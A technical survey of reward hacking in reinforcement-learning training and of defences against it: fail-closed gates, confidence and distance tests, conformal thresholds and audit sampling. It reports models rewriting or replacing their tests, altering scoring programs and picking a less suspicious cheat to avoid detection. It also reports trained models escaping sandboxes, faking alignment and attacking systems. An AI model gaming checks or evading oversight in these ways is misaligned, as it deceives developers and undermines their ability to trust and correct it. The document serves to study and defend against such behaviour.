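Two copies of Olmo-3-7B were trained for about 500 steps, the first against the original check and the second against the check with renaming. The original check gave each answer up to 10 points. In the first run, the rewards under the two checks stayed close until about step 250. The reward under the original check then kept rising while the reward under renaming leveled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero. Each condition had only one run, but the runs differed only in the check, and the gap was large.

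Helff and colleagues also gave 1,000 puzzles to released models. The table shows the results on the 250 hardest.

| Model | Found a real rule | Passed only by listing or a similar trick |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 24% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 74% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 3% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0% |

Listing was mostly a fallback for hard puzzles and was almost absent on the easiest ones, even for GPT-5 nano. It also became more common as GPT-5 mini's reasoning effort increased, from no cases at low effort to 32 at medium and more than 80 at high. Some lists were disguised as rules, such as "a train is eastbound if it has car 0_1 or car 10_1".

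Helff and colleagues attribute the behavior to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, since none of the models without such training showed it. OLMo-3.1, which had more of this training than OLMo-3, produced 13 such answers across all the puzzles, while OLMo-3 produced none. But OLMo-3 also had this training, and OpenAI has not published how it trained the GPT-5 models, so the controlled training runs are better evidence that the check caused the behavior.

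### A policy that could rewrite its own tests

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied a model that could edit the check. The model had to combine a set of numbers into an expression that equals a target, and it could change both its solution file and the file containing the test. It could pass by solving the puzzle, by changing the numbers or the target to make the puzzle easy, or by replacing the test with one that always returns true. A separate calculation with the original numbers showed whether it had really solved the puzzle.

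Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models directly with reinforcement learning. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzle.

Khalifa and colleagues then took the models that had not cheated, fine-tuned them on 15,599 solutions written by o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and repeated the experiment. They had kept every solution that passed the tests, as developers commonly do. About 190 of these, or 1.2%, were cheats, because o4-mini sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer. The fine-tuned models hardly cheated at first. But within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B had learned to cheat, and their cheating rates peaked at 80% to 90%. When the researchers removed the cheats from the fine-tuning data, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's cheating rate stayed near zero throughout, so that model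 had learned to cheat because of those 190 examples.

Other models cheated less: Llama-3.1-8B almost never did, and the cheating rates of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. In a comparison using 2,000 fine-tuning examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats, three small models all started cheating sooner at the higher shares. Llama-3.2-3B eventually reached a cheating rate of about 80% whatever the share.

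The examples also affected which trick the model learned. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated almost entirely by replacing the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had been given no examples, always changed the target to a number it could reach.

The cheating carried over to ordinary programming problems. Khalifa and colleagues gave the trained models HumanEval tasks with up to three visible tests, and a judge model flagged programs that simply returned the expected results. Among programs that passed the visible tests, the flagged share rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. For Qwen3-8B, it was 3% after fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning. These rates are approximate because the judge's agreement with human labels was only moderate to substantial. The models had learned something more general than one exploit, since returning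 expected results is different from replacing a test file.

A drop in cheating may not last. Gupta and Joshi describe another experiment in which the model being trained could overwrite its evaluator. It tried early on, failed and stopped, then later tried again and succeeded. By the end, Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, cheated on 99.9% of its attempts and solved 1.2% of the problems.

### What separates the two groups of runs

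Errors were common from the start in Zhang's runs, while cheating in the fine-tuned Countdown models started close to zero. But only the cheating grew, so the initial error rate can't explain the difference.

| | Leaky MBPP tests | Label lists | Editable test file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the same trick passes | usually one problem | every puzzle | every puzzle |
| Model size | 1 to 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 3 to 8 billion |
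| Exploitation during training | no growth | grew from about step 250 | up to 80–90% in two models |

The first row gives the most likely explanation. It fits Li and colleagues' hypothesis that errors spread when they pass the check on many prompts, which has so far been tested only in a tiny model. Training on the other 249 problems does little to reinforce a program that mishandles one problem's unusual inputs, whereas replacing the test file earns a reward on every puzzle.

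Even a trick that works everywhere does no harm until the policy produces it. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters at first didn't lead them to exploit the tests, even though the tests were exploitable. Examples of a trick in earlier training data can lead the policy to produce it, as they did in the Countdown experiments. Difficulty also matters, because when a policy can't solve a task, the group contains no honest solution that could be rewarded alongside the trick. This fits the finding that label lists were concentrated on the hardest puzzles.

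Model size could explain part of the difference, since Zhang's models were the smallest. A larger model might find a trick that works across many leaky test suites, such as returning the expected results for common test inputs. Training one larger model against both kinds of error would help settle the question, but none of these studies did this.

### Formal proof checkers

A formal proof checker is the most reliable check of this kind. In a language such as Lean, the statement and the proof are both code, and a small program called the kernel verifies every step. The main risk is therefore a formal statement that doesn't match the intended problem, rather than a wrong proof. For example, someone translating a problem into Lean might accidentally assume that a number is both greater than 5 and less than 3. Any conclusion follows from that contradiction, so a policy could earn the reward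 without doing the intended mathematics.

Such mistakes are common enough to matter. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five formal benchmarks that reported 4,833 faults and proved 398 of them mechanically. The audit found trivially true statements and loopholes in the surrounding software, which inflate scores, and statements that were impossible to prove, which lower them.

The risk is greater when a model also does the translation. One system that translated answers into Lean before trying to prove them had a precision of 84.5%, so about one in six of the answers it accepted was wrong. These errors did little harm in training, where the researchers used the policy's most common answer as the key and required a Lean proof of it. For one model, the average score over nine benchmarks was 35.40, compared with 35.56 when the true answers supplied the reward. Using the most common answer as the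 key limited what the policy could exploit, so the result may not hold for a policy that writes its own formal statements.

### Test exploitation in laboratories' own training

Developers of leading models train on many more kinds of task than these experiments cover, and they seldom publish error rates for their checks. The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In February 2026, the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that didn't mention one. It was also adding disclaimers to its answers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Both habits probably exploited judgments of the model's writing more than tests of its code.

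By spring, Anthropic was producing new training environments (tasks together with their checks) faster than it could examine them. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month, and in that time it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems that included exploitable checks, broken tasks and wrong settings. The share with exploitable checks is not public. Some flawed environments had stayed in use because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms.

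A model can also apply these habits to the tests developers use to evaluate it. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the system card (safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview, lists several cases from evaluations of dangerous capabilities. In two, the model altered the scoring program to always return a perfect score. In another, it had a nearly perfect submission that obviously came from cheating, but it reasoned about how to avoid detection and chose a less suspicious one. A developer who looked only for implausibly high scores would miss this case.

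Evidence is mixed on whether exploiting tests makes a model behave worse elsewhere. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude models that had learned to exploit coding tasks. As Khalifa and colleagues summarize it, these models went on to fake agreement with their developers' aims, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage code for safety research.

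Anthropic later ran a more extreme version of this experiment, training a model from its large Opus class on 80 real environments with exploitable checks. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its restricted environment and attacked other organizations' systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, and to give advice on building biological weapons if that would satisfy a grader. Qi, Wright and colleagues, who ran the experiment, report that the model they started from never launched an unauthorized cyberattack, which makes the training a likely cause. Because all 80 environments were exploitable, the experiment shows what concentrated exposure can do, but not how a few flawed checks in a normal mix of environments would affect a model. None of the publicly available models that Anthropic tested in the cyberattack simulations behaved as badly.

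Researchers outside Anthropic have found weaker effects. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on various exploitable coding tasks. Both learned to cheat and also cheated on new tasks with a different structure, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. Both also became more prone to what OpenAI calls *reward-seeking*, which means acting on a view of what the grader rewards. But neither developed the severe misbehavior that Anthropic reported. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, ran their own version of the 2025 experiment outside a production setting and saw low rates of misbehavior on all but one of their evaluations. The models, tasks and evaluations all differed, so it's not clear which difference explains the weaker results.

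In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The company suspects that flawed training environments contributed. It later investigated one failing behind the incidents, the models' tendency to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and found no single root cause. Such reasoning appeared in Anthropic's reinforcement learning runs but did not become more frequent as training went on. It probably would have if the checks had been rewarding it directly.

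## Rejecting outputs the check does not recognize

Some of the policies described above earned rewards with empty outputs or with solutions that broke off before reaching an answer. A simple rule could have rejected these outputs before they were sent to any judge. A *fail-closed* gate generalizes this rule by failing any output that the check can't grade confidently.

This principle comes from computer security. Saltzer and Schroeder called it *fail-safe defaults* in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), and it means that a system should refuse access unless a rule explicitly grants it. Their main reason was that mistakes are easier to notice in a system that refuses by default. Such a mistake usually locks out someone with a right to enter, which soon comes to light. If the system allows access by default, a mistake lets in someone who should stay out, and normal use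 may never reveal it. False passes in training are also hard to notice, because they raise the reward and look like progress. A false rejection lowers the reward, but nobody complains about it, so the developer should record the reason for every fail.

### What should count as a fail

In code, the verdict should start as a fail and become a pass only after every condition is met.

| Problem | How it can become a pass by accident | Fail-closed treatment |
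|---|---|---|
| Timeout or crash | The error handler skips the test | Retry if the machine was at fault, then fail |
| Unparseable verdict | The program looks for "no" in the judge's reply and doesn't find it | Pass only on an exact "yes" |
| Empty or truncated output | The judge fills in the missing answer | Fail before the judge sees it |
| Low confidence | The judge gives "yes" a probability of 51% | Pass only above a higher threshold |
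| Unfamiliar output | Nobody validated the check on outputs of this kind | Pass only within the validated range |

Dropping outputs that time out instead of failing them creates an incentive to time out, even though it may seem fairer. Suppose that 4 programs in a group of 16 pass, 8 fail and 4 hang. If hanging counts as failing, all 12 programs that do not pass get a GRPO advantage of −0.58. If the developer drops the 4 that hang, the 8 failing programs get −0.71 and the hanging ones receive no penalty.

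Some developers penalize degenerate outputs more heavily than wrong ones. *C-GRPO* (Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) gives a reward of −1 to any output with fewer than five tokens or fewer than eight different characters. This matters most when a group contains no correct answer. If 4 of 16 wrong outputs are empty and all 16 earn 0, the policy learns nothing from them. If the empty ones earn −1, standard GRPO gives them an advantage of −1.73 and the other wrong outputs +0.58. This pushes the policy away from empty outputs, but also towards non-empty wrong ones. The thresholds are also low enough that an output containing only "Let's solve this problem step by step." would avoid the penalty.

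When every output in a group fails, the policy learns nothing from that prompt. *JURY-RL* (2026), which uses a verifier to check the policy's most common answer, treats this as a defect because learning can stall. When verification is inconclusive, the method penalizes the most common answer and rewards the more popular of the remaining ones. This keeps the policy learning, but it rewards unverified answers, so the gate is no longer fail-closed.

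### Confidence thresholds

A judge that answers yes or no gives "yes" some probability p, and normally passes the output if p is above 50%. A *reject option* lets a classifier withhold its verdict when it is unsure. *Selective classification* is the study of the resulting trade-off between *coverage*, the share of inputs that get a verdict, and *selective risk*, the error rate among those verdicts. In a fail-closed gate, a withheld verdict counts as a fail, so the risk that matters is the share of confident passes that are bad.

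Suppose a false pass does λ times as much harm as a correct pass does good. Passing an output then has an expected value of p − λ(1 − p), which is positive when

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

The threshold is 80% if λ is 4 and 99% if λ is 99. Rejection needs a penalty too, because the safest threshold would otherwise reject everything. *Learning Conformal Abstention Policies for Adaptive Risk Management* (2025) sets its thresholds by minimizing an objective that includes the error rate and a multiple of the share of withheld answers.

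The rule for λ works only if p is calibrated, meaning that 80% of the outputs with a p of 80% are good. In practice, confidence is a rather weak filter. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) withheld a model's least confident answers, and on average 75.0% of the remaining answers were correct across six datasets, the best result among the methods it compared.

A second signal can help if it is independent of the first. In *When Are Finite-Sample Certificates Non-Vacuous for Verifier-Guided RLVR?* (2026), selecting by confidence alone gave an accuracy of 71.7% and a "harmful risk" of 0.0589. Adding a separate verifier signal gave 73.8% and 0.0392. An earlier version of the method combined confidence with an "agreement" score, but that score was the larger of p and 1 − p, so it added no new information.

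The main weakness of a confidence threshold is that a check can be highly confident about outputs it misjudges. The process reward model that Tiwari and colleagues tested gave a perfect score to a single harmless sentence, so no threshold would have rejected it. Training also pushes the policy towards outputs that the check is confident about, because those earn a reward.

A developer can send uncertain outputs to a better judge instead of failing them. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) does this with pairs of outputs that a fast reward model can't rank confidently. This clearly outperformed sending the strong judge the same number of randomly chosen pairs. It keeps good outputs that a strict threshold would reject, but a bad output that the reward model confidently rates as good never reaches the strong judge.

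### Distance and density

An unfamiliarity test compares an output with those on which the developer validated the check. One common measure uses the check's internal representation of the output, a list of numbers s. If the validated outputs have representations with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the *Mahalanobis distance* of the new output is

$$D = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu)}$$

For a single feature, D is the distance from the mean in standard deviations. For several features, it also accounts for how they vary together. Suppose two features each have a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9, because the features rarely move in opposite directions. If the representations follow a normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared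 distribution with one degree of freedom per feature. For two features, a test that rejects 1% of familiar outputs rejects any with D² above 9.2, so it would accept the first point and reject the second.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, applied this to reward models. They trained a reward model to discard details that don't help predict which outputs people prefer, then measured how far outputs were from those the policy produced before reinforcement learning. Across four language models and fifteen datasets, outputs that GPT-4 labeled as reward hacking were consistently outliers. The share of outliers rose sharply when hacking began, so it can serve as a warning sign.

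They also subtracted a multiple of D from the reward. The table compares Llama2-7B trained with this penalty to two alternatives that used the same reward model, with GPT-4 choosing the better response.

| Compared with | Prompts | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Harmlessness | 39.2% | 44.5% | 16.3% |
| No penalty | General instructions | 28.6% | 43.8% | 27.6% |
| KL penalty | Harmlessness | 30.0% | 45.8% | 24.2% |
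| KL penalty | Helpfulness | 57.0% | 30.0% | 13.0% |

The distance penalty helped most where hacking would otherwise have persisted, and it restricted the policy less than a KL penalty did. But GPT-4 both labeled the hacked outputs and judged the comparisons. It checked for known habits, such as excessive caution and repetition, so these results would not include exploits that GPT-4 missed.

Whether the method works depends on the representation. In an ordinary reward model, Miao and colleagues found that outliers were more scattered and did not reliably indicate hacking. A developer who adds a distance test to an existing judge therefore has to confirm that it separates good outputs from bad ones in that judge's representation.

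A density test uses probabilities instead of distances. The developer trains a language model π<sub>val</sub> on the validated outputs and rejects a new output if any of its tokens is too improbable:

$$\min_t \; \pi_{\text{val}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) < \tau$$

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. They called a response supported if each of its tokens was possible under the distribution of the reward model's training data. The reward model's accuracy was 75.9% when comparing supported responses with those of the starting policy. For unsupported responses, its accuracy was 58.1%, not much better than guessing.

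Dai and colleagues then trained policies with the lowest possible value assigned to unsupported tokens. The policies' scores rose steadily on a larger reward model that stood in for human judgment. Policies trained with most of the alternatives, including a KL penalty and groups of four reward models, ended up exploiting the smaller reward model. The models in a group can all overrate the same unfamiliar output, so disagreement between them does not always reveal uncertainty. The new method also allowed a larger KL divergence before exploitation began, because it restricts the kind of output rather than the distance from the starting policy.

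A test that rejects an output if any token falls below the threshold becomes stricter as outputs get longer. If one token in 1,000 falls below the threshold in good outputs, a good 1,000-token solution has a 63% chance of failing. Averaging over tokens avoids this, but then a short trick in a long, ordinary answer can go undetected because it barely changes the average.

A bad output can also consist of familiar text. "Let's solve this problem step by step." opens many good solutions, so every word in it is probable. The only improbable token is the marker that ends the output right after it, and a density test that leaves out this marker would miss the problem. As Li, Wu and Liu found with one judge, filtering out suspicious strings may barely help, because ordinary words can also get a false pass.

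### Conformal thresholds

All these tests need a threshold. *Conformal prediction* is a way of choosing one that guarantees an error rate without assuming anything about the shape of the score's distribution. The developer collects n outputs, calculates a score for each, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the k-th lowest, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

A new output is *exchangeable* with these n if all n + 1 were equally likely to come in any order. In that case, if no scores tie, the new output's score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. It is therefore at or below the threshold with probability k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − δ. For 999 outputs and a δ of 5%, k is 950 and the probability is exactly 95%.

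The guarantee depends on which outputs the developer uses to set the threshold. If the developer uses the unfamiliarity scores of 999 good outputs, the gate will reject at most 5% of new good outputs, but it could pass any number of bad ones. To limit false passes, the developer has to set the threshold with bad outputs. The score could be the judge's confidence, with only outputs above the threshold passing. Guaranteeing a false-pass rate of at most 1% then requires at least 99 bad outputs, and 0.1% requires 999. With fewer, no score in the sample is high enough to serve as the threshold, and the fail-closed choice is to pass nothing. If 10% of outputs are bad, finding 999 bad ones means labeling about 10,000, and that number grows as the policy improves and bad outputs become rarer.

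The guarantee also applies only to the average false-pass rate. A gate can have a rate of 1% overall and still wrongly pass nearly every output of one rare kind.

Training breaks the guarantee more directly, because the policy's new outputs are not exchangeable with the old ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal prediction to put an interval around each reward, and gives outputs with wide intervals less influence in GRPO. The paper illustrates the need for this with a group of four responses whose average score was 9. A padded response scored 20 and so got an advantage of +1.66, while a concise, helpful one scored 8 and got −0.15.

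Their method reduced reward hacking on three preference datasets. However, they calibrated the intervals on data like the reward model's training data but scored outputs from a changing policy, so the stated coverage no longer holds. The intervals may still show which rewards are less reliable. Reducing an output's influence is also weaker than failing it. *RewardUQ* (2026) notes that some methods penalize uncertain samples and others filter them out, and only filtering is fail-closed.

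One remedy is to recalibrate during training, as Fayyazi and colleagues do at regular intervals with fresh outputs from the current policy. Their thresholds set how many outputs to draw for each prompt, and the method reached about the same accuracy as standard GRPO with 49% to 70% fewer outputs. A gate could be recalibrated on the same schedule, but it would need new audit labels each time, and the guarantee would still weaken between calibrations as the policy changed.

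Another remedy is to limit the policy so that the old data remain informative. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, point out that estimating the risk of many policies and choosing the most ambitious one that looks safe favors policies whose risk the data underestimate. They start from a reference model whose risk is known to be acceptable and restrict the trained policy to

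$$\pi^{(\kappa)}(y \mid x) \propto \min\big(\pi(y \mid x),\; \kappa\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Apart from the rescaling, no output can become more than κ times as likely as before. To choose κ, the method weights each labeled output by how much more likely the new policy is to produce it than the old one, then raises κ until the estimated risk reaches the limit. The estimate includes one imaginary new output that has the largest possible weight and is assumed to be bad.

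This imaginary output makes the method fail-closed. With 999 labeled outputs and an unchanged policy, the imaginary output adds 0.1 percentage points to the estimated risk. If the new policy can make some output 100 times as likely as before, the imaginary output adds 100/(999 + 100), or about 9 points. A policy that moves far from the labeled data therefore can't meet a strict risk limit, whatever the labels are.

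In one experiment, a small language model designed artificial sequences under a constraint. Without the control, more than 80% of its outputs soon broke the constraint. The control limited violations, but only limits above 60% also improved performance, and only slightly. A training gate needs much stricter limits, which would keep the policy much closer to where it started. The guarantee also has a small error term that depends on how much κ would change if one labeled output were replaced. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) notes that the guarantee controls the risk only in expectation, so the risk from an individual calibration can be higher.

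### What an added test gains and costs

Suppose the developer in the example with 10,000 outputs adds a familiarity test that rejects 5% of the good outputs that passed and 80% of the bad ones.

| | Check alone | With the familiarity test |
|---|---|---|
| Good passes | 8,820 | 8,379 |
| Bad passes | 10 | 2 |
| Bad share of passes | 0.11% | 0.02% |
| False-pass rate | 1% | 0.2% |
| False-rejection rate | 2% | 6.9% |
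| Youden's index J | 0.970 | 0.929 |

This is a good trade for training data that the developer collects once and never optimizes against. The share of bad outputs falls by a factor of nearly five, while one good output in twenty is lost and J falls slightly.

The gain is much smaller once the policy optimizes against the gate. Suppose the gate makes an error five times rarer but doesn't eliminate it. By the two-bin formula, raising the error's probability to q takes at most q ln 5 more nats of KL divergence. That is 0.8 nats if the policy produces the error half the time, and 1.6 nats if it always does. For an error that starts at one in 10,000, the total KL divergence needed to make it certain rises from 9.2 to 10.8 nats. It also takes about five times as many outputs for the error to appear, but a run of 128,000 outputs would still have a 92% chance of producing it at least once.

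A second score can also cancel the gain from the familiarity test. In the earlier example, bad passes scored 6.9β higher than good ones and ended up as 53% of passes. The familiarity test would reduce that share to about 19%, but an extra score advantage of only 1.6β, or 0.06 points at β = 0.04, would bring it back to 53%.

Which outputs make up the remaining 20% therefore matters more than the 80% figure. If the test rejects every output of one kind, the policy can exploit the check only with outputs of another kind. If the test rejects most outputs of a kind but accepts some variants, the policy can learn to produce those variants.

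### How strict to be

The case for a strict gate is that training usually recovers more easily from false rejections than from false passes. In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, systematic false rejections mostly delayed learning, while false passes caused plateaus and collapses. A policy can normally write a good answer in many ways, so it can still learn from the good answers that the gate accepts.

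A model can't learn a subject in which the check rejects every good answer. The 441 good answers that the check rejects in the example could be spread evenly over all prompts, or they could be every good answer in one branch of mathematics. The check rejects 5% of good answers overall in both cases, so the developer should calculate the rate separately for each subject.

A familiarity test is also most likely to reject the outputs that are most useful for training. A correct solution to a hard problem may use a method that the reference model almost never tries, and it will look just as unfamiliar as a new exploit. No test can reliably separate the two without further evidence. The limit that Moya and colleagues proved for regularization also holds for any other correction based only on the training record, because the check gives good passes and false passes the same verdict. The record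 would be the same if some of the good passes were bad and some of the bad ones were good. A developer can get around this limit by sending unfamiliar passes to an expert and using those the expert finds good to extend the validated range.

The policy may also learn to make its outputs look familiar. Once a familiarity test affects the reward, it becomes part of the check, with its own errors, and its score is no longer independent evidence. Miao and colleagues report few outliers when they penalize distance, but the penalty would reduce outliers even if the policy had found an exploit within the normal range. It is safer to keep at least one test out of the reward and use it only for monitoring.

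A more active defense is to train the detector on new exploits. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to exploit a reward model and a second, the detector, to recognize the exploits from the reward model's internal representations. The detector then lowers the reward for suspicious outputs during ordinary training. A detector trained on one kind of task helped suppress exploits on others, but it can still miss exploits unlike any that the first model found.

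### Why detection is not much easier than classification

It might seem easier to notice that an input is suspicious than to classify it correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that the advantage is limited. The theorem concerns a *detector*, which is a classifier that can also reject its input. A detector is robust at distance ε for an input x if it classifies x correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the right label or rejects it. Tramèr shows how to turn any such detector into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2:

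1. Take an input x′ that an attacker has moved by at most ε/2 from the original x. If the detector gives it a label, use that label.
2. If the detector rejects x′, search all inputs within ε/2 of x′ for one that it accepts, and use that input's label.

The search always succeeds, because the detector accepts the original x, which is within ε/2 of x′. Any input the search finds is within ε/2 of x′, and therefore within ε of x. The detector is robust within that distance, so any label it gives must be correct.

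Error-correcting codes work the same way. If we send each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but correct only one. The theorem also holds in reverse. We can turn a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting any input within ε/2 of one that the classifier labels differently.

Neither construction is practical, because searching every nearby input would take far too long for a neural network, so the theorem does not rule out that efficient detectors are easier to build than efficient classifiers. Tramèr thinks this is unlikely to explain strong detection results, because a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does, and the construction needs no additional data.

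The theorem can be used to test whether a detector's claimed robustness is plausible. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any known. One detector for small color images was claimed to be 75% accurate against changes of size 2.9. If so, it could be turned into a classifier with the same accuracy against changes of size 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks, and stronger attacks later broke several of them. Where mathematical proofs backed the claims, detectors and classifiers matched closely. For example, one detector had a proven accuracy of 37% against changes of a certain size, and a classifier had 39% against changes half that size.

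The theorem doesn't apply directly to a gate in language-model training. It assumes that the correct label stays the same within some distance of an input, whereas a policy can rewrite its whole output. A gate can also reject more good outputs than these detectors can and still be useful, because the policy can learn even when many are rejected. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that a simple unfamiliarity test can make up for a weak check. A developer who claims that such a test catches nearly all exploits should support the claim with results from policies trained against the complete gate, including the test, rather than from a fixed collection of old exploits.

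## Estimating how many passing outputs are bad

Moya and colleagues prove that the training record, however detailed, is not enough to determine what share of passing outputs is bad, even though it contains every output and verdict. The developer also needs audit labels from outside the record. Experts can label only a tiny fraction of the outputs, so the developer has to choose carefully which ones to label and allow for errors in the labels.

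### Why the training record is not enough

The record in the proof contains every prompt, output and verdict, along with the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients at each step. Two hypothetical runs have the same starting policy, check, training algorithm and random numbers, but every passing output is good in the first run and some are bad in the second.

1. The two records are identical before training starts.
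2. Suppose they are still identical after some number of steps. Both runs then choose the same prompt and draw the same output. The check returns the same verdict in both, because its verdict depends on the output's text and not on whether the output is really good.
3. Both runs therefore make the same update and add the same line to the record, so the records also match after the next step.

A monitor that reads only the record will raise an alarm in both runs or in neither, so its chance of detecting bad passes equals its chance of a false alarm.

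Knowing that some passes are bad doesn't show which ones. Swapping the good and bad groups in any division of the passes leaves the record unchanged, so the monitor makes the same prediction about a given output in both cases and is wrong in one of them.

These proofs rule out a guarantee that covers every division into good and bad. A monitor can still succeed if it uses knowledge of the task. Anyone who reads "Thought Process:" knows that it doesn't solve a mathematics problem, which excludes every division in which that output is good. An audit label provides the same kind of knowledge about one output at a time.

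### Counting bad passes in a random sample

The simplest audit is to sample passing outputs at random from the current policy and have an expert label each one. Sampling from all outputs would waste labels on failures, which earn no reward. On a prompt with a 1% pass rate, for example, 1,000 outputs contain only about ten passes. An estimate based on an earlier policy's passes may be out of date, because training changes which outputs the policy produces.

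Write b for the bad share of passes. If b is the same for every draw, the chance that n audited passes are all good is (1 − b)<sup>n</sup>, which falls to 5% when nb is about 3. A clean sample therefore shows with 95% confidence that b is at most about 3/n. This is the *rule of three*. If k of the n passes are bad, the upper limit is the value of b that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} b^i (1-b)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

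For large samples the limit is a multiple of 1/n that depends only on k:

| Bad passes found | 95% upper limit on the bad share | Audits needed for a limit of 0.11% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 2,700 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,300 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 5,700 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 9,600 |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 15,400 |

Confirming the 0.11% from the example with 10,000 outputs would take an audit of about 2,700 passes that finds no bad ones. A policy whose true share of bad passes is 0.11% would nearly always fail this test, because 2,700 of its passes contain three bad ones on average. Even with a true share of 0.01%, the chance of finding no bad passes is only 76%.

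The textbook formula for a range with both a lower and an upper limit (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) works badly with small counts. If 3 of 500 passes are bad, it gives −0.08% to 1.28%. A common fix is to add two bad and two good outputs to the sample before applying the formula, which gives 0.13% to 1.86%, close to the exact answer. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use the same kind of adjustment in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

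All these formulas assume independent draws, but outputs for the same prompt tend to share errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a checker's failures had a correlation of 0.53 among eight outputs for the same prompt, although part of that may reflect the prompt's difficulty. If bad passes clustered as strongly, auditing eight passes per prompt would divide the effective sample size by 1 + 7 × 0.53, or about 4.7. The 2,700 clean audits would then count as about 570 independent ones, and the upper limit would rise from 0.11% to 0.52%. Auditing one or two passes from each of many prompts is therefore better than auditing many passes from a few.

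Covering every prompt helps further because the training prompts are a fixed list. In *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, Sarkar and Baichoo (2026) found that differences between questions accounted for about three quarters of the variance in correctness among answers chosen by best-of-64. An audit that samples every question equally often avoids that part of the variance, which would halve the standard error. The proportion may differ for bad passes. The developer also needs an interval that accounts for this design, since an ordinary binomial interval is just as wide as before. Two audited passes per prompt are enough to estimate the variance within prompts.

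### Auditing suspicious passes more often

A random sample is inefficient when bad passes are rare and the developer has some idea where they are. For example, the developer might suspect passes that a stricter check rejects, that are unusually long or short, or that score very high on a second measure. In a *stratified* sample, the developer divides the passes into groups, audits each group at its own rate, and weights each group's result by the group's size.

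Suppose the policy has produced 100,000 passes, of which 2,000 look suspicious. The developer can afford 1,000 audits.

| Group | Passes | Audited | Found bad | Estimated number bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 2,000 | 200 | 60 (30%) | 600 |
| Other | 98,000 | 800 | 2 (0.25%) | 245 |
| All | 100,000 | 1,000 | 62 | 845 |

The estimated bad share is 0.85%, not the 6.2% of audited passes that turned out bad. If group h contains a fraction W<sub>h</sub> of the passes and p<sub>h</sub> of its n<sub>h</sub> audited passes are bad, the standard error is

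$$\sqrt{\sum_h W_h^2\, \frac{p_h(1-p_h)}{n_h}}$$

which is 0.18 percentage points here. A simple random sample of 1,000 would have a standard error of 0.29 points, and it would take about 2,450 audits to match the stratified sample.

Nearly 90% of the remaining variance comes from the ordinary passes, where the estimate rests on only two bad outputs. The exact 95% interval for that group runs from 0.03% to 0.90%. If exactly 30% of the suspicious passes are bad, the share of all passes that are bad could range from 0.63% to 1.5%. Auditing only the suspicious passes would have missed about 245 bad ones and given no evidence that they existed. Zhang's audit of 2,821 rewarded programs has this limitation because it covered only programs that the added tests had rejected.

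The same idea works without groups. The developer gives each passing output i its own probability ρ<sub>i</sub> of an audit and divides each bad output found by that probability. With N passes in total, the estimate is

$$\hat{b} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{\text{audited } i} \frac{\text{bad}_i}{\rho_i}$$

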